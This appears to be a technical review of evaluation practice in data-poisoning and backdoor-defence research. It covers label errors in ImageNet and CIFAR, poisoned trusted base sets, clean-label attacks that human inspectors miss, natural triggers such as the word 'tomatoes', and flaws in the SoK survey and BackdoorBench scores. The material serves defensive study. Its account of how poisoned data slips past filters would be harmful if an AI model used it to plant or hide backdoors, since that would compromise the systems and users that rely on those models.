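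The remaining option is to measure the poison's effect on small models and assume that it carries over to large ones. The evidence is mixed, even for attack success. Souly and colleagues found nearly the same threshold across a twentyfold range of model sizes, and in *PoisonForge* size did not significantly predict attack success rate. But in *Phantom Transfer* the attack worked on more targets as the model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Its success also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. A threshold found for one kind of attack may therefore not apply to another.

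Clean performance is even harder to predict from small models. Chaudhari and colleagues found that training on the same worked solutions lowered benchmark scores for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but raised them for models with 7 and 14 billion. A reference based on the small models would have wrongly predicted a drop in the larger models' scores.

The pretraining results raise a similar problem, because both the exponent a and the constant C were larger for larger models at the end of the planned training. For example, if a small model has Δ = b and a large one has Δ = 3b^1.5, the damage at a 1% poison rate is 1% for the small model and 0.3% for the large one. At a 20% poison rate, it is 20% and 27%. Small models can therefore overstate the harm to large ones at low poison rates and understate it at high ones.

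## Audits of data that were assumed to be clean

The clean training runs in these comparisons use images and text that others collected and the researchers seldom inspected. In a poisoning paper, "clean" usually means only that the researchers have not yet added their own poison. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, put the word in quotation marks when describing the attacker's starting dataset.

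Treating the original data as clean is often good enough for measuring a single attack. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 original pictures already have wrong labels. The poisoned network and the original-data oracle both train on nearly all of these errors, so the difference between them still comes mainly from the attacker's changes. The oracle's score is less trustworthy, because the errors may have lowered it. A filter may also delete some of the errors along with the poison, and the defended network could then beat the oracle because it trained on fewer wrong labels. If someone had planted a backdoor in the data before the researchers downloaded them, the oracle would have that backdoor too.

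### Wrong labels in standard datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited the test sets of ten popular datasets. They used a classifier to pick out examples whose labels looked improbable, then had five crowd workers check each one, or only a sample of them for the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. The table gives the results for five datasets common in poisoning research.

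| Test set | Examples | Labels judged wrong | Share | Agreed replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 725 | 2.90% | 173 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |

The last column counts the cases where most workers preferred the classifier's suggestion. In the other cases, workers disagreed with each other, or saw both classes or neither. For most of the 725 IMDB reviews, no answer had a majority, so many of those labels may be debatable rather than wrong.

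The audit also missed errors that the classifier had not flagged. When experts checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, they rejected 16% of the labels, which raised the estimated error rate for the whole set to nearly 20%. More than half of the rejected labels were for pictures that showed both the labelled object and another one.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators draw boxes around the objects a viewer would notice in all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, which researchers commonly use as a test set. They counted a label as correct if it matched any of these objects. By this standard, about 12% of the labels are wrong, including 3.8% on pictures that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that the two agree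 on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the pictures. Any exact error rate for ImageNet therefore depends on who checks the labels and what rule they use.

Training labels matter more for what an oracle learns, but people have checked them much less. Volkov and colleagues make no claims about ImageNet's training set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes an automatic check in which models predicted the labels of training pictures they had not trained on, and matched about 90% of them. The remaining 10% isn't an error rate, because it includes the models' own mistakes and because some of the matching labels may also be wrong. Even so, pictures that were already mislabeled could easily outnumber the poisoned ones in an experiment that alters 1% of the data.

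### Test labels that cap or reorder the scores

Let w be the share of test labels that are wrong, a the network's accuracy on correctly labelled examples, and r the share of mislabelled examples on which it repeats the wrong label. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − w)·a + w·r.

A perfect classifier has a = 1 and r = 0, so it scores 1 − w. This cap hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where Guo estimates w at 0.8% from about 50 human votes per picture. A perfect classifier would therefore score 99.2%, well above the roughly 93% that many of the oracles reach.

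The best networks have already reached the cap on ImageNet. Leaving out the pictures with no valid class, Volkov and colleagues found 4,150 wrong labels among 48,114, which puts the cap, the score of a network that always gives the correct label, at 91.4%. The network EVA-02 scores 91.3% on the original labels. However, its accuracy is only about 97% on pictures whose original label is right, which implies that it repeats the wrong label on at least a third of the mislabelled pictures. It presumably learned these errors from similar ones in its training data.

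An oracle gets credit for such repeated errors, and a defence can lose that credit by deleting mislabelled training pictures. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures, 1,000 of them mislabelled:

| | Oracle | Defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 9,000 properly labelled pictures | 8,100 | 8,190 |
| Repeats the wrong label on the other 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Measured accuracy | 85.0% | 83.9% |
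| Gives the true class on the other 1,000 | 500 | 700 |
| True accuracy | 86.0% | 88.9% |

The defended network is better on both groups of pictures, yet its measured accuracy is 1.1 points below the oracle's.

Relabeling has changed how real models rank. On ImageNet's original labels, Volkov and colleagues found that EfficientNetV2 beat SigLIP2 by 87.1% to 85.8%. On the new labels, SigLIP2 led by 88.4% to 88.2%. Wrong labels explain only part of the change, because the new scoring also accepts any object in the picture.

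Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the whole ImageNet test set left the ranking of 34 networks largely unchanged. But on the 1,428 pictures with an agreed replacement label, the ranking nearly reversed. The large network NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The audit's design may explain part of this reversal, because the replacement labels were suggestions from a ResNet-50 and may favour networks of the same family.

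Label errors are more common in some newer benchmarks, such as BIRD, which tests systems that turn questions into database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that correcting a sample of BIRD's answers changed the scores of 16 systems by −7% to +31% in relative terms, and moved some systems nine places up or down the ranking. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that about 37% of the tasks in a later, cleaned-up version of BIRD still have errors, and that score gaps of up to about five points on that version don't establish which system is better.

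Wrong labels also mislead anyone who studies an oracle's mistakes to learn what is hard for it. Guo found that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified a quarter of the ImageNet validation images, and that 28% of those images were mislabeled. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% were mislabeled.

### A trusted sample with a little poison in it

Some defences start from a base set, a small sample that the defender believes to be clean. These are oracle defences if the sample is in fact clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five of them with base sets that were not clean.

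The Frequency Detector is used to find poisoned images in a dataset, and MNTD is used to detect backdoors in trained networks. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove backdoors, and MW-Net trains a network on data with wrong labels. Each method is scored differently, so for comparison the table gives the result with no defence or with random guessing.

| Defence and score | No defence or guessing | Clean base set | Contaminated base set | Poison in base set |
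|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, poison found | 50% | 99.95% | 3.1% | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD, detection score (AUC) | 50% | 99.9% | 62.8% | 10 of 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse, ASR | 97.4% | 18.8% | 62.7% | 30 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU, ASR | 97.4% | 12.6% | 81.8% | 8 of 1,000 |
| MW-Net, clean accuracy | 70.0% | 91.2% | 81.8% | 20 of 100 |

Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as a dramatic loss of performance when less than 1% of the base set is poisoned, and Han and colleagues repeat the figure in their paper on SAGE, but it is accurate only for I-BAU. The base set was exactly 1% poisoned for the Frequency Detector and MNTD, 3% for Neural Cleanse, and 20% for MW-Net, which still did much better than no defence. The Frequency Detector's result is the most alarming, because a single poisoned image made it far worse than guessing.

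A defender without a trusted source would have to pick the base set out of the suspect data. Zeng and his co-authors tried five automatic methods on CIFAR-10, and some did worse than choosing at random. One method reconstructs a typical image of each class from the trained network and selects the images closest to it. Under the Narcissus backdoor attack, all 100 images it selected from the target class were poisoned, whereas a random choice would have included about ten poisoned images.

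### Forty-eight inspectors

The researchers then tested whether people could do better. They made 16 datasets, each poisoned with a different attack and containing 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 10% of them poisoned. They recruited 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each dataset. Each inspector saw only one dataset and judged whether each picture was clean and matched its label.

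| What the attack changes | Attacks | Poisoned pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Labels and pictures | 10 | 10.8% |
| Pictures only | 5 | over 86% |

When the labels were right, the inspectors were hardly better than chance, since flagging a random tenth of the pictures would miss 90% of the poisoned ones. They also rejected about 9% of the clean pictures.

If an inspector checks 1,000 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and misses 86 of the poisoned ones while wrongly rejecting 9% of the 900 clean ones, the approved set has about 904 pictures and is still 9.5% poison. Even when the attack also changes labels, about 11 poisoned pictures remain among some 830. That is 1.3%, which is above the 0.8% at which the defense I-BAU failed.

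Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only CIFAR-10. Its pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and people may notice more in larger ones. The figure for attacks on labels alone comes from three inspectors. But the study undermines the idea that a quick look at the pictures is enough to certify a base set, and clean-label attacks are designed to pass that kind of check.

The tool Meta-Sift searches for a subset of the data such that a network trained on it has a high loss on the rest. Under a wide range of attacks, it selected base sets that contained no poison. It relies on the assumption that poisoned data differs from clean data in a way that affects the loss.

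### When a trigger is also a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence needs some assumption of this kind. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. Guarantees in that field depend on knowing something about the clean data, such as that they are roughly normally distributed. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

To illustrate the problem, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained network more likely to classify it as a cat. The hats work as a backdoor trigger, but a dataset in which many cats wear hats could also exist without an attacker. An algorithm given the same pictures and labels in both cases would have to produce the same answer, so it would be wrong in one of them. The argument resembles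 the newsletter example, where two different rules could explain the same emails.

The hats in the experiment were visibly artificial, and Khaddaj and colleagues only suggest that better editing could hide this. Their conclusion is also limited to what a defender can learn from the data alone. A defender with an untouched copy of the dataset, or reliable records of where each picture came from, could tell which pictures had been altered. Researchers who poison a dataset have records of their own changes, but usually not of where the rest of the data came from.

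The paper sorts existing defences by their assumptions. Some assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a network's internal features, and others assume that the trigger is small. Jin and colleagues' filter assumes that training on poisoned data does not help with clean data. An attacker who knows a defence's assumption can try to violate it. A clean-label attack can violate the filter's assumption because the poisoned images have correct labels.

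Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For any feature, let g(k) be the average output on held-out examples with that feature, for networks trained on exactly k examples that have it. Output here means the margin by which the example's label leads the other classes. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more training example adds. For a working backdoor, g is low when k is zero and high when all the poison is present, so the strength must be large somewhere in between. That g is low at zero is itself an assumption, since a clean network sometimes gives the attacker's answer anyway. And a large strength somewhere doesn't guarantee that the trigger is stronger than every natural feature at the value of k where the method compares them.

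They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with eight combinations of attack and poison rate. For each, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data, estimated how much each training picture affects the outputs on the others, and searched for groups that reinforce one another. They then deleted the 10% of pictures that appeared most often in such groups, or 20% in one case, and retrained. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

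In one of the eight cases the assumption failed at first. The attacker had poisoned 2,500 pictures, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250, enough to establish the backdoor so well that further examples added nothing. Using smaller subsets solved the problem, but the researchers diagnosed it using the true list of poisoned pictures, which a defender would not have.

The method also deletes a fixed share of the data even if nobody has poisoned it, in which case it would remove pictures with some strong natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, reasoning that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would itself make a better trigger. They target features by their effect on the network, whereas most poisoning papers use "clean" to describe only where the data came from.

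### Triggers that nobody planted

Such natural triggers exist in standard datasets. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer". Reese and colleagues, using the example of a network that associates cows with grass, say that such shortcuts make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one.

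Tao and colleagues systematically searched 56 downloaded models that others had trained in the normal way and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. In one sentiment classifier, inserting the word "tomatoes" turned 90% of the test reviews they tried from positive to negative. Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the network's design and training.

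The count depends on which triggers qualify as natural. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of language models for program code, uses the term only for triggers that come from features of the training data. Many of Tao's triggers are patterns optimised against a trained model, and some may not correspond to anything in the data.

An attacker can also use objects already in the pictures as triggers. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a search of public image collections for objects that appear alongside many different classes. Relabelling the pictures that contain such an object makes it a trigger without editing the images. Networks trained on the relabelled data responded reliably to the trigger and lost little clean accuracy.

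An original-data oracle learns any natural triggers in its dataset. A repair that matched the oracle perfectly would remove the planted patch but leave the network as vulnerable as before to natural triggers such as tennis balls. Tao and colleagues report that further training to remove these weaknesses lowers accuracy by less than two points, so a developer who wants a safe model may reasonably aim for something better than the oracle.

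### Suspect data without an attacker

In a poisoning experiment, the researchers know that the deleted examples were malicious. Vedernikov's study of engagement recognition has no attacker, so retraining without the people whose clips had the highest average loss tests whether their data were harmful. The labels are subjective judgments, and a high loss might mean that annotators labelled someone's clips badly or only that the person is unusual.

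The table gives the accuracy before and after removing up to five people from each dataset.

| Dataset | Everyone | Without 1 | Without 3 | Without 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngageNet | 68.91% | 69.93% | 70.68% | 70.40% |
| DAiSEE | 64.74% | 65.53% | 66.20% | 65.98% |

All six retrained models beat the original by 0.79 to 1.77 points. Vedernikov infers that a small group of people did most of the harm and that removing more people starts to discard useful variety.

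The evidence for this pattern is thin. The EngageNet scores come from 1,071 validation clips, so the largest gain is 19 clips, and the drop from removing three people to removing five is three clips. Vedernikov reports no repeated runs with different seeds, so the gains may partly reflect retraining noise in the single baseline for each dataset. A comparison with several random removals of three people would show whether removing people by loss ranking works better than chance.

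Even a reliable gain would not show why the removed data were harmful. The validation and test labels come from the same kind of subjective annotation as the training labels, so a model may score higher because it agrees better with the annotators' habits. The model may also get worse for people who resemble those removed, while its average score improves because the test set contains few of them. Having annotators review the removed clips without knowing the original labels or the model's predictions would help distinguish badly labeled clips from clips of unusual people.

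## A survey of what backdoor-defence papers report

Many papers on backdoor defences don't appear to include a reference model. The best evidence comes from the 2025 survey *SoK*, for which Abad and colleagues collected 183 defence papers published between 2018 and 2025 at four security conferences and five AI conferences. They recorded each paper's datasets, networks, attacks and scores, what the defence needs to work, and whether the paper discusses the defence's effect on a model without a backdoor.

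### Scores that the papers leave out

| Score | AI conferences | Security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | about 65% of papers | about 80% |
| Clean accuracy | about 48% | about 39% |

At least 41% of the security papers, and at least 17% of the AI papers, must therefore report ASR without clean accuracy. Readers of those papers can't tell how much accuracy a model lost when the defence lowered its ASR. But some defences only detect backdoored models and leave them unchanged, and for those a false positive rate is more informative than clean accuracy.

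These percentages are also an upper limit on the share of papers that compare clean accuracy with an oracle's, since a paper can report a defended model's accuracy without training a model on clean data. Abad and colleagues add that many papers omit the attack's success rate without a defence, which is the starting point for any recovery fraction. Studies of attacks may include a reference value for clean accuracy more often. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a software platform for testing attacks and defences, observed that most studies judge an attack by its success rate and by the drop in clean accuracy, and a drop has to be measured from such a value.

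Most of the 183 papers don't discuss how the defence affects a model that hasn't been attacked. Recent papers discuss this more often, but Abad and colleagues describe the information as vague. They recommend that every paper report clean accuracy with the defence applied and no backdoor present.

The survey's percentages are approximate. Abad and colleagues complain that papers use inconsistent names for the same score, so other readers might classify some papers differently. They also write that most defences are tested on three datasets but that 73% are tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile. The survey leaves out journals and respected smaller conferences, and it covers only part of 2025. Most of the papers are about images, so the percentages may not hold for work on language models.

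### Running defences on data without poison

Abad and colleagues also ran about 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). They used poison rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and added runs with no poison. They therefore trained networks with and without a defence on both clean and poisoned data, which are the four training runs needed to separate a defence's side effects from the attack's damage.

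The table shows average clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. The column for poisoned data averages over the four poison rates. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and the 79.9% accuracy that undefended networks reach on clean data.

| Defence | Clean data | Poisoned data | Loss without poison | Further loss with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 74.9% | – | 5.0 points |
| ABL | 79.9% | 51.3% | 0.0 | 28.6 |
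| PDB | 71.6% | 63.0% | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Incompatibility clustering | 69.2% | 67.1% | 10.7 | 2.1 |
| NAD | 68.3% | 63.4% | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 39.1% | 40.3 | 0.5 |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 11.6% | 67.3 | 1.0 |

PDB plants a harmless backdoor of the defender's own, and NAD fine-tunes the network with a cleaned-up copy as its teacher. On poisoned data, both finish about 17 points below clean training. For NAD, 70% of that gap also appears in runs on clean data, compared with about half for PDB.

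Incompatibility clustering, the filter by Jin and colleagues, lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10. In Abad and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy on clean data by nearly 11 points and gave little protection, with an average ASR of 80% at a poison rate of 5%. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and they accept that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. A developer who tuned the filter for 100 classes might lose much less accuracy.

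The losses are also uncertain because the averages leave out failed runs. BadExpert, a defence that detects triggered inputs, averaged 82.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 data, 2.5 points better than no defence. But the undefended average is also 82.4% without the VGG-19 networks, so BadExpert may have no results for that design. Similarly, if incompatibility clustering failed on the vision transformer, the most accurate of the four designs, its loss on clean data would be 6.9 points instead of 10.7.

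ABL's perfect score on clean data is suspicious for another reason. ABL picks the training examples the network learns fastest, assumes they are poisoned, and makes the network unlearn them. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, note that it always picks 1% of the data. If Abad and colleagues used the same share, ABL made each network unlearn 500 clean pictures without loss of accuracy. That is possible, but the 79.9% could also mean the unlearning step never took effect in those runs.

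### Collapsed networks on ImageNet

The runs at a poison rate of zero matter even more on ImageNet, where most of the defences performed badly. Undefended networks trained on clean data averaged 69.4%.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | ASR, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | 70.9% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| ABL | 69.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| I-BAU | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
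| NAD | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

With 1% poison, ABL and I-BAU both stopped the attack but left the network useless. I-BAU also ruined the network when the data were clean, so its default settings are probably wrong for ImageNet. ABL's networks collapsed only when the data were poisoned, which suggests that the problem is in how ABL responds to the poison.

NAD's ASR of 50% probably has nothing to do with a backdoor. Its accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, and a network this inaccurate may well give every picture the same label. That network's ASR is then 100% if the label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise, so an average of 50% would mean that half of the networks gave every picture the target label. NAD's ASR was also 50.0% at a poison rate of zero, which supports this explanation. Reback, another defence with 0.1% accuracy, had an ASR of 62.5% without any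 poison, which is five networks out of eight.

The survey's baselines also omit the ASR of a clean model on the attacker's triggers. For undefended networks trained on clean data, they give only accuracy. This hardly matters on CIFAR-100, where ASR at a poison rate of zero was below 1% with every defence. The clean-model ASR would be most useful for AdvDoor, one of the five attacks, because its trigger is an adversarial pattern of the kind that can also fool clean networks.

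One of the ImageNet baselines looks wrong. The undefended ResNet-18 scored 57.7% after training on clean data, but its averages under the five attacks ranged from 63.8% to 65.2%. Poison is unlikely to raise accuracy by six points, and retraining noise on ImageNet is only about 0.1 points, so the clean network must have trained differently or stopped early. A defence that lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 64% to 60% would seem to beat clean training. The error also explains why Meta-Sift appears to be 1.5 points better than no defence. Replacing the 57.7% with the average of the five poisoned results raises the overall baseline to 71.0%, almost exactly Meta-Sift's score.

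The accuracy a defence loses on one dataset is a poor guide to what it will lose on another. In its own results, Meta-Sift lost 67 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and apparently none on ImageNet. The loss also depends on network design. On MNIST, many defences preserved the accuracy of convolutional networks but considerably reduced that of the vision transformer. Pang and colleagues had also found that defences which alter a trained model can stop many attacks but significantly reduce accuracy.

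### Scores that start from the backdoored model

A shared benchmark could spare each research team the work of training its own references. The first version of *BackdoorBench*, from 2022, covers 8,000 combinations of attack, defence, poison rate, dataset and network, and scores them by clean accuracy, ASR and corrected accuracy. The extended version of *BackdoorBench* adds two combined scores. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) is

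DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2.

The robust improvement rate (RIR) uses the rise in corrected accuracy in place of the fall in ASR. Both scores measure every change from the backdoored model, so neither uses the benchmark's figures for normal training.

As a result, DER does not increase when a defence restores accuracy that the attack removed. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, VGG-19 scored 72.4% on CIFAR-100 after clean training and averaged 51.7% under the WaNet attack, with an ASR of 34.2%. A defence that reduced the ASR to zero but left accuracy at 51.7% would have a DER of 0.67, the same as one that also restored accuracy to 72.4%. The first defence would leave the network about 21 points less accurate than a cleanly trained one.

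DER can also be higher for a defence that destroys the network than for one that does nothing. A defence that does nothing scores 0.50, while one that lowers ASR from 80% to zero and clean accuracy from 70% to zero scores 0.55.

RIR has a different problem, because a perfect repair gets a different score on each dataset. Suppose the backdoored network never labels triggered pictures correctly, and the repaired one classifies them as accurately as a clean network classifies ordinary pictures. With the benchmark's main network design, the RIR is 0.97 on CIFAR-10, where the clean network's accuracy is 93.7%, but only 0.79 on Tiny-ImageNet, where it is 57.8%. An RIR of 0.78 could therefore mean a nearly perfect repair on Tiny-ImageNet but a mediocre one on CIFAR-10.

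Leaving out the clean model can also affect how researchers interpret their results. The extended benchmark measures how well a defence restores correct labels by how close the sum of ASR and corrected accuracy is to 100%. The shortfall is the share of triggered images that get a wrong label other than the attacker's. It was smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by the German traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The researchers note that the number of classes increases in the same order, and suggest that having more classes makes the correct label harder to recover.

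Even a network with no backdoor would mislabel about 6% of CIFAR-10 pictures, 2% of traffic signs, 29% of CIFAR-100 pictures and 42% of Tiny-ImageNet pictures. These ordinary errors probably explain most of the difference between the two easier datasets and the two harder ones. They can't explain why the traffic signs came out worse than CIFAR-10, so the number of classes may still have some effect. Subtracting the clean network's errors on the same triggered pictures would show how large that effect is.

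### The run that the benchmark lacks

*BackdoorBench* has three of the four training runs. It never applies a defence to clean data, as its poison rates start at 0.1%. The missing run is especially relevant for Fine-Pruning and ANP, two defences that prune neurons, because they can lose clean accuracy even if there is no backdoor to remove. Wu and colleagues allow this accuracy to fall by up to 10% of its starting value, so a CIFAR-10 network that starts at 93.7% could end at 84.3% and still be within the limit.

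Wu and colleagues chose not to tune each defence separately, partly because of the computation required and partly because a real defender would have no rule for finding the best settings. Computation is a much weaker reason for leaving out the runs on clean data. These runs don't depend on the attack, so covering 16 defences, four datasets and four network designs would take at most 256 runs, which would add about 2% to the 11,492 evaluations in the extended benchmark.
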